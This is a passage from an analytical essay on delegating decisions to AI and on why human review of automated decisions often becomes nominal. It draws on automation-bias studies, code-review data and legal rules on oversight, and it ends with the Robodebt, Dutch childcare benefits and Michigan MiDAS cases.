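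Delegation might also help groups to cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) discusses how delegating to agents with preset behaviour can act as a commitment. The ten firms could each instruct their software to keep human review as long as the other nine do, and to drop it otherwise. A firm that dropped review would then cause a loss of 2 for every firm, including itself, so none would want to. This only works if the firms can inspect each other's instructions and can't secretly change them, which would be hard to arrange among competitors.

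### Evidence from companies

Some executives talk as if they were in a race. When the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the Block layoffs and a count of more than 100,000 technology workers laid off in 2025, with AI named as a main cause in over half the cases.

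Employees also delegate to AI because management requires it. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that teams asking for more staff must first show why AI couldn't do the work. He also made AI use part of performance reviews. An employee under such a rule has a reason to delegate even where it makes the work worse, because her manager can more easily see whether she used the tool than whether she checked its output.

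*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) collects similar statements from Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce. Rohde thinks they show managers using AI to justify smaller workforces, rather than AI replacing each missing worker. Wages are a large and visible cost, so cutting them improves the accounts at once, whereas the loss of expertise shows up later and isn't recorded in any budget. Managers can also misjudge the savings. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Better tools than those of early 2025 may well save time, but the trial shows that a firm can see a saving where there is a loss.

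Most of this evidence is about headcount. A company can cut staff and still review its important decisions, and it can also stop giving staff time for review without cutting anyone. Executives also have a motive to blame AI for layoffs, because investors prefer that explanation to an admission that the company hired too many people. So these cases make it quite believable that companies are under pressure to automate, but they are weaker evidence of pressure to review less.

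Companies also pull back from using AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had boasted that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents, began recruiting people again in 2025 after its chief executive admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. The same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had linked to a voice bot, after call volumes rose and the union challenged the cuts. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies said they had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier.

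These retreats are evidence against a one-way race to delegate, but they happened where failure was easy to see. A customer who gets a useless answer can complain the same day, whereas an applicant whom a screening system wrongly rejects usually never finds out, and neither does the employer. Retreats are therefore likely to be much rarer in work where weak review does the most lasting damage.

Firms are already liable for their AI systems' errors, though the sums can be tiny. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. A firm can afford many errors at that price. Insurers worry more about larger claims. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related liabilities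 from some policies. An insured firm pays for errors through its premium, which may hardly depend on how carefully it reviews decisions. Without cover, it faces the full loss, so L rises. A small firm that would go bankrupt before it could pay a large claim might not care, but its larger customers might refuse to deal with it uninsured.

Regulation can also set a minimum level of human review. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems once those provisions apply, and a rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of cutting review first. The requirement is only useful if the people doing the oversight can catch errors.

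### Backlogs and budgets in public agencies

A benefits office has no competitor to take away its claimants and can survive for decades while doing its job badly. It also gains less from saving money than a firm does. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that American agencies generally can't keep their surpluses, and an agency that spends less than its budget may get a smaller one the next year. On these grounds alone, we would expect agencies to delegate more slowly than firms.

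An agency often can't choose how much work it takes on. Suppose it receives 1,200 claims a week and its staff can decide 1,000 by hand. The backlog grows by 200 a week, or more than 10,000 a year. If a caseworker still spends a tenth of the usual time on each claim the AI system assesses, the agency can keep up by delegating about 19% of claims. If budget cuts reduce its capacity to 700 claims a week by hand, it has to delegate 46%. The error rate doesn't enter this calculation. The agency delegates as many claims as it must to keep up, and it can clear the backlog sooner by spending less time on each one.

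Huang and colleagues reach a similar result when they limit an employee's time. The employee may be unable to do the task by hand or check the AI's work thoroughly, and so delegates it with little checking. Budget cuts could therefore keep increasing delegation for years after AI stops improving, even if computing gets no cheaper. Clearing the backlog might not end the pressure, either. Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that demand for public services tends to grow to meet the supply, so a faster office may attract more claims.

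Staffing cuts of this size do happen. In February 2025 the US Social Security Administration announced that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000, while its duties to claimants stayed the same. This puts the agency in the same position as the office with the growing queue, though it doesn't prove that the agency reviews automated decisions less carefully.

Agencies also face constraints that firms don't. Claimants can often appeal to an independent body, legislators can demand explanations, and the law may reserve a decision for an official. In a 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to remove barriers to using AI. It also required human oversight and a way to appeal for uses with serious effects on people, although agencies' AI officers can grant waivers.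 A right to appeal does little for a claimant who doesn't know she has grounds. Many countries also limit damages claims against the state, so for agencies L is often mostly political embarrassment.

### Rivalry between states

States compete too, and an army that decides too slowly can lose. Rohde argues that once politicians describe AI adoption as a matter of national advantage, restraint becomes politically harder even where the technology has obvious limits. States are like the ten firms without the courts, because no one can make a state pay for 70% of the harm its hasty delegation causes to others. Governments would have to rely on treaties and ways to verify compliance. A plateau might ease this rivalry somewhat, because a government would no longer fear that its rival was about to get a much better system, though it could still fear that the rival would use the same system more aggressively.

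*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, offers a tempting way to measure what a cautious country would give up. It compares an economy that uses AI only as a tool for human workers with one in which autonomous agents can replace them. Across 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2045, the tool economy grows by an average of 2.0% a year and the agent economy by 5.8%. Without AI, the figure is 1.8%. By 2045, the agent economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as the tool economy. A government that believed these estimates would find it very hard to insist that humans make decisions.

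Very little of that difference would remain if AI stopped improving at its late-2026 level. Sytsma assumes that each agent is at least as productive as an average worker, and up to ten times as productive, but acknowledges that existing systems may fall short of this. The six models Hong tried did fall short. In the simulations, agents also do research on their own, and starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, their numbers can grow faster than the hardware they run on. Most of the extra growth depends on agents dominating research, and the improvement is marginal when they make up only 10% to 50% of researchers.

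Computing costs could keep falling after a halt, and investment in data centres, which Sytsma finds to be among the strongest influences on the result, could continue too. But the study also assumes that developers have solved the problems of safety and control, and that the transition costs nothing. In the stopping-point model's terms, it estimates s and sets e·L to zero, so it can't be used to work out how much a government should delegate. The tool economy grows slightly faster in about 2% of the simulations, those with inefficient agents and too little computing power. A country with the agents of 2026 might be closer to these cases than to the average, and would then lose little growth by keeping people in charge.

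## When human review controls a decision

Premise 3 is that the review which survives years of delegation is often nominal, even though a person still signs every decision.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. A person can do that reliably only if she has what they call causal power (some action of hers would avert the risk), epistemic access (she knows which action and when to take it), self-control (she is able to carry it out) and fitting intentions (she wants to). In an office, these conditions amount to having information, time, competence and authority, and facing no penalty for disagreeing.

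Suppose an AI system recommends refusing some disability benefit claims, and a caseworker has to sign each refusal. Her screen may show the recommendation and a score but not the doctor's letter that the system misread. She may have the letter but only two minutes to review the whole file. She may have plenty of time but too little experience of assessing claims herself to recognise a misreading. Or she may spot the error and tick "disagree", but the payment system uses the original recommendation anyway. Sterz and colleagues call a choice like this last one a pseudo-option, and one of their examples is a stop button that doesn't work.

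Penalties for disagreeing are harder to see because nobody has to forbid it. Agreeing might take a caseworker one click, while disagreeing takes a written justification and shows up in her monthly figures. She is held responsible if she wrongly overrides the system, but not if she follows the procedure and agrees with its mistake. If she cares about claimants, she will still override it sometimes, but probably only when she is very sure.

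Any one of these gaps can make her review nominal. If a caseworker's overrides have no effect, doubling her time per file won't help, so an office can spend heavily on review and see no improvement.

Even a conscientious reviewer can fail if the job is dull enough. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and real autonomy. An employer trying to spend less on review has little reason to pay for either.

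*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents make most of this harder. An agent produces plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. It may also ask for permission so often that users stop looking at what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan to describe what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position, and some of their evidence is users' own accounts, but such shortcuts are plausible when someone has to approve a hundred steps in a morning.

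A reviewer also has to be able to evaluate the system. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares several cases. COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque mainly because its method is a trade secret. If the developer disclosed it, anyone with statistical training could assess the tool. Disclosure helps less with the newest AI models, which can detect tests and adjust their behaviour. A capability plateau would keep the models from becoming harder to evaluate, but would not make evaluation easier.

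### Five reviewers and 1,000 decisions

Time is the easiest of these conditions to quantify. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day and 40 of them are wrong. Five reviewers have seven hours a day each. A proper check takes ten minutes per decision and catches half of the errors in the decisions reviewed.

The reviewers have 2,100 minutes in total, enough for 210 checks. If they pick cases at random, they see about 8.4 of the day's 40 errors and catch about 4. Checking every case would take 24 reviewers, who would still catch only 20 errors. The office could instead ask the five reviewers to sign all 1,000 decisions, at about two minutes each, and its records would then show that a person had reviewed everything.

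Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. If they do this to 2% of the correct decisions they check, they add about four errors a day, nearly as many as they catch.

Sorting the cases by risk can change this a lot. The table compares ways of choosing cases, assuming that the same five people do 210 checks in total under each one.

| How the office chooses 210 cases | Errors among them | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Net errors removed |
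|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| By a score that puts 60% of errors in the riskiest 210 | 24 | 12 | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| By a perfect score | 40 | 20 | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| By a misleading score that puts 10% of errors there | 4 | 2 | 4.1 | −2.1 |

Much depends on where the score comes from. The obvious choice is the system's own confidence, which works if that confidence tends to be low when the system is wrong. If it is typically high when the system is wrong, reviewers do slightly more harm than good, as the last row of the table shows.

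Sorting worked in MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women. An AI system scored each mammogram, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image. In results published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group, and did 44% fewer readings. A follow-up in *The Lancet* (2026) counted cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which the radiologists had missed. It found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so the lighter workload had not let more cancers through. However, at least one radiologist still read every image, and missed cancers eventually become apparent, which may never happen with a wrongly refused benefit.

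An office that checks only high-scoring cases can't tell when its score has stopped working, so it makes sense to check some cases at random too. At 30 a day, reviewers would check 7,500 random cases in a 250-day working year. About 300 of these would be wrong, and the reviewers would find about 150. A manager reading the records would put the error rate at 2% instead of 4%, unless she knew how many errors her reviewers miss.

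Review can weaken even if the AI system doesn't change. If the office doubles the system's caseload to 2,000 a day without hiring more reviewers, random review catches about 5% of errors instead of 10%.

### Automation bias

The example assumes that a reviewer with ten minutes finds half of the errors. Whether that is realistic depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their explanation that people have limited attention and give less of it to whatever the machine seems to be handling.

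Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries on 16 multiple-choice questions each. They answered each question alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with its sources. After judging whether the sources supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and only one physician did worse overall.

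Most of the harm came when CORA's answer was wrong but looked well supported. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians' judgements about the sources weren't randomly assigned, so the sources may not have caused the difference. If they did, a reviewer can be misled even when she looks for supporting evidence, as most people would tell her to.

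The study's counts also allow a less flattering comparison. CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, which is better than the physicians managed with its help. It was wrong in the other 92, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right. As reviewers of CORA, then, they caught a third of its errors and let in more than twice as many that it had avoided. (They were trying to answer questions, of course, not to review a machine.)

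Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites reviews from the same year which found that clinicians with language models beat clinicians without them on several kinds of diagnosis, although the results vary and publication bias is a concern. An average improvement is good for patients, but it doesn't show that the clinician could overrule the model when it mattered.

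Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice address that question more directly. In a study that *AI Consilium* also discusses, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with respiratory failure. The clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly without help. Advice from a systematically biased AI model lowered this by about 11 percentage points, and pictures explaining the model's reasoning did not remove the effect. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a similar trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors who received ChatGPT's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The course clearly did not fully protect the doctors from the errors, although some of the gap comes from losing good advice, and the trial can't measure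 how much because no group worked without AI.

Adding explanations is a popular remedy, but it can backfire. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research in which detailed explanations gave busy clinicians more to read and pushed them back towards accepting the recommendation. It might work better to show the system's answer only after the reviewer has recorded her own, since people are more likely to agree with an answer they see first. Chanda and colleagues used this order, so their physicians probably resisted CORA more than they would have in an office that puts the recommendation at the top of the file. Reviewing in this order also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole task.

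Experiments may also overstate how well reviewers find errors, because they include many more errors than ordinary work does. CORA was wrong in one decision out of eight. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search artificial images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the same applies to case files, reviewers could miss a larger share of errors when the system makes fewer of them.

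### Review under a productivity target

Most experiments last an hour or so, while premise 3 is about what happens to review over years. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that timescale, with 28 months of records from a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

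The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests each in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimate that using AI tools multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.5. The pull requests also got larger, so developers hadn't simply cut the same work into smaller pieces.

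The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but its reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, and handled the extra load by approving roughly twice as many changes without comment.

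Two common measures of quality changed little. Developers merged 85% of what they wrote, down from 91%, and undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before.

These flat rates are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If reviewers had been stopping a lot of broken code, halving their comments should have produced a burst of reverts, and it didn't. The old comments may have caught few serious defects, or AI review may have caught them instead. The models also improved during those months, which may have hidden some of the damage, and He and colleagues couldn't separate that effect from growing use. If AI stopped improving, there would be no better models to make up for weaker review.

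But the revert rate can stay flat even when reviewers catch fewer errors, because developers only revert the faults they notice. If 4% of merged changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of them, the revert rate is 2%. If faults rise to 6% and developers notice only a third, it is still 2%. Fast growth in the number of changes also lowers the rate for a while, because developers revert a change some time after merging it, and by then there are many more new changes to divide by. The merge rate is even less informative, since lax reviewers would merge more.

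Bug fixes are the most worrying item. The study estimates that they grew 2.6 times per developer while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The extra fixes may repair old faults or new ones made by AI, and the records don't show which. Developers weren't noticeably more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, which is mildly reassuring. But none of these figures would include faults that take a year to matter, or code that nobody on the team understands any more.

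Evidence from other software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code over time, on both AI-written and other changes. AI-written changes were less likely to receive a human review, typically by 8 percentage points, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat its code. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged open-source changes by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes from four of five AI agents drew more comments than human ones, and He and colleagues find slightly more comments on AI-written changes when they compare similar changes by the same author.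 Reviewers seem to lack time to review code in general, rather than to be more lenient with AI code.

### Deference in private conversations

Outside work, people often hand decisions to AI without being responsible for reviewing anything. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered if her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions go against her values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured a conversation's potential to lead to disempowerment.

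One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. In a typical severe case of the last kind, a user repeatedly asked for the exact wording of messages to a romantic partner and sent what Claude wrote. Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In about 0.05%, a user adopted a false belief, and in 0.02%, a user took an action they seemed to regret. The second figure may be too low, because people who regret an action may never return to tell the chatbot.

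The exact rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a one-level error matters. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential. If the model had wrongly rated 5% of the moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up about a quarter of the severe total. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated such conversations more favorably than average. The increase may partly reflect a change in which users gave ratings.

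These findings are about individuals, and a society could keep control of its institutions even if many of its members deferred to AI. Someone who lets Claude write her messages has given up authority only over her own life, and she can still vote, sue and change her mind. Sharma and colleagues note that deference isn't disempowering in itself and that the loss Kulveit and colleagues describe is more permanent and structural. Consistent with this distinction, moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, where much workplace delegation happens.

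An institution can also lose control while everyone in it thinks clearly. The five reviewers in the example would miss 36 of the 40 errors even if each of them knew exactly how unreliable the system is, cared about the people affected and resented the workload.

Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two. Before people have to compete with AI agents, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. If teams that use AI produce work that costs less but reflects their members' values less, they could still win, and important work would gradually reflect less of what people want. This could happen even if AI stops improving, but the conversations in the study come from a consumer service and can't show whether it is happening.

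### Legal duties of human review

Some laws require a person to take part in important decisions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those employers use for hiring or agencies use for benefits. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

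An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Once the duties apply, they will cover most of what Sterz and colleagues ask for. But Article 14 sets no minimum time per case, so the five reviewers could have excellent training and full authority and still get only two minutes each.

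Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises. European data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result, so a company can't avoid the rule just by adding a signature. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. People who challenge a decision usually struggle to prove that the human review wasn't meaningful, because the file shows the reviewer's name and a time but not whether the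 reviewer read anything.

California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions raises the same question about what a human has to do. A manager who approves a list of dismissals at one name a minute has taken part in each decision but arguably made none of them.

Courts have sometimes settled for warnings about a tool's limitations. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing if the score was not the determining factor and came with a written notice of those limitations. Rost points out that the court could not check the tool's secret method. A judge who reads the notice knows the score may be wrong but still cannot tell whether it is wrong for a particular defendant.

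*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight the policies assign to them. The requirement then gives legislators and the public a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a human will make the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

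The argument holds even if review reduces errors. Suppose an office's staff make 25 errors in every 1,000 decisions by hand, and the AI system makes 40. With the useful risk score from the table, the five reviewers reduce that to about 32. If the legislature approved the system because it was promised this review, claimants end up with about seven more wrong decisions a day than when staff decided by hand.

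Sterz and colleagues read the evidence as more mixed. People catch machine errors in some settings, and researchers know something about which ones. In one promising method, the system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On certain tasks, this works better than letting a person choose freely. On this view, lawmakers should specify the conditions for effective oversight rather than give up on it.

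Another reply is that Green's argument depends on what would happen without the duty. If a legislature would have rejected the system, he is right that the duty did harm. If the agency would have bought the system anyway, claimants are better off with 32 errors than with 40. Budget pressure makes this second case more likely for an agency with a growing backlog. The duty also gives a lawyer something to ask about in court, such as how many files the reviewer signed that day.

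Neither reply undermines Green's own proposal, because it requires agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. This is feasible. Many airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, so managers know what share each screener finds. A benefits office could likewise plant errors among its case files to measure what share its reviewers catch.

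## Automated decisions in government

Governments let human review lapse in large benefit systems years before they had useful language models. The best-documented cases come from Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan. The software was far simpler than a 2026 language model, and in Australia it did little more than divide one number by another. Judges, auditors and public inquiries later established who had checked what, which makes these cases a good test of premise 3. But they are famous failures, so they can't show how often automation fails this badly.

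### Robodebt

The Australian government ran a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces much of the Commission's overview.

The Department of Human Services had compared recipients' declared income with tax records for years. When the two didn't match, an officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact payment details. Officers did about 20,000 of these reviews a year, choosing the files where an overpayment looked most likely. Under Robodebt, the recipient instead got a letter telling her to explain the mismatch online. If she didn't, the software divided her income evenly across the fortnights of the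 period, recalculated her benefit and raised a debt. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

Income averaging, which spreads income evenly across fortnights, gives wrong results for anyone whose earnings vary. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December, and then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing, declares this correctly and receives a benefit of A$560 a fortnight. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. With no income, she is entitled to the full A$560, so she has been paid the right amount.

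The tax office has a record of A$26,000 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. With an income of A$1,000, her benefit would have been

560 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$110

The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over six months. The 10% penalty that the department also charged brings the debt to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

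A phone call to her employer would have revealed the mistake. The dates of her job would have revealed it too, since averaging her income over July to December alone gives the correct A$2,000, but employers only had to tell the tax office which financial year the income belonged to. She could have ended up with the debt even if she answered the letter honestly. It asked her to confirm her employer's name and her earnings for the period, which were both correct, and didn't warn her that the department would then average the earnings.

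The error in robodebt's income averaging was easy to foresee. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge wrote that officials and ministers should have known that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. An expert witness to the Commission pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were at particular risk because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

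Officials also had reason to expect that most people wouldn't reply, since only about 40% had made contact during the pilots in 2015. The department still left the compliance team's phone number off the letters, to push people towards the website. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Over the life of the scheme, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The error rate is hard to state because debts based on averaging alone were legally invalid, but an unknown number of these people had been overpaid. In early 2017 officials said that 20% of people had explained the mismatch and turned out to owe nothing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, found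 that this matched the older manual process, Gizmodo Australia reported. The figure leaves out wrong debts against people who never replied, and even an unchanged error rate harms far more people when the number of cases multiplies.

### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers at the Department of Social Services first warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which bases benefits on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of calculating payments would stay the same.

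By January 2017, Australian newspapers were running many stories about wrong debts. The Ombudsman's report that April, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), might have ended the scheme. But after a good deal of input from the department's staff, the Ombudsman found that the system raised accurate debts from the information available, and avoided the question of whether averaging was legal. Ministers then cited the report as proof that averaging was legal.

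Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, rejected averaging in several cases. The department corrected those debts but kept averaging other people's income. The rulings were unpublished, so other claimants couldn't easily use them. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the government a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and officials never asked for a final version. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Commission called the ineffectiveness of these checks disheartening in its preface.

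Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019, and their lawsuits led the government to stop raising debts from averaged income alone. That September, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income couldn't prove a debt without other evidence. The government announced the change on 19 November.

The Australian government later cancelled the debts, refunded the money and paid another A$112 million to settle a class action. It had expected a wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the scheme's eventual cost at A$565 million, before a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Claimants had reopened the case after the Royal Commission disclosed thousands of new documents. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth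 of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), which approved the second settlement, also noted many documented deaths connected with the debts. The last payments should arrive by July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a self-learning model to give applications for childcare benefits a risk score. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they received no information about why an application had scored highly. Many of them therefore had little basis for disagreeing with the software. The model used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as one of its risk indicators. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

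The way the authority applied the law had severe consequences for parents. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid a small part of her own contribution might have to return the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Officials could also refuse her a normal repayment plan if they classified her conduct as deliberate or grossly negligent.

Some of the unfair treatment didn't involve the risk-scoring model. In a notorious 2014 case, an anti-fraud team stopped benefits for hundreds of families because the families all used the same childcare agency. People had selected those families without using a risk score.

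In 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors disregarded it. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority the same year. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept investigating, and so did the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. The country's highest administrative court had accepted the all-or-nothing repayments for years and only changed its position in October 2019.

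In December 2020, the Dutch parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") found that ministers, officials, parliament and the courts had all contributed to the harm. The government resigned a month later, although its prime minister, Mark Rutte, returned to office after the next election. The state has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000. The risk model has no official error rate, partly because so many decisions besides its score contributed to the harm.

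### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which had a very high error rate, to process claims and identify fraud. The agency was short of money. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion.

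MiDAS compared information from claimants with information from their employers and flagged differences. In some cases it spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month period, the same mistake as in the Robodebt example but with a shorter period. The agency then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped checking once she found work. If she didn't answer in time, the system recorded fraud. She could then have to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount.

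The agency later reviewed a large batch of these automated findings and found that 93% were wrong, affecting more than 20,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found only 8% of fraud findings survived appeal. The appeal figure would be weaker evidence by itself, because innocent people are probably more likely to appeal. But the auditor also found that the agency had often not notified people properly, so many couldn't appeal in time.

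A later review, described by Robert Charette in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, covered more cases. Of the 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. Of the 22,589 in which a person had played some part, 44% were wrong, or nearly 10,000.

This is some of the most useful evidence on premise 3, because it is a count of real decisions over almost two years. Cases with human involvement had a much lower error rate, so that involvement may have prevented many errors. However, the agency didn't assign cases at random, and staff may have handled the ones where fraud was more obvious. Even with human involvement, the error rate was far too high for any process meant to establish whether someone had lied.

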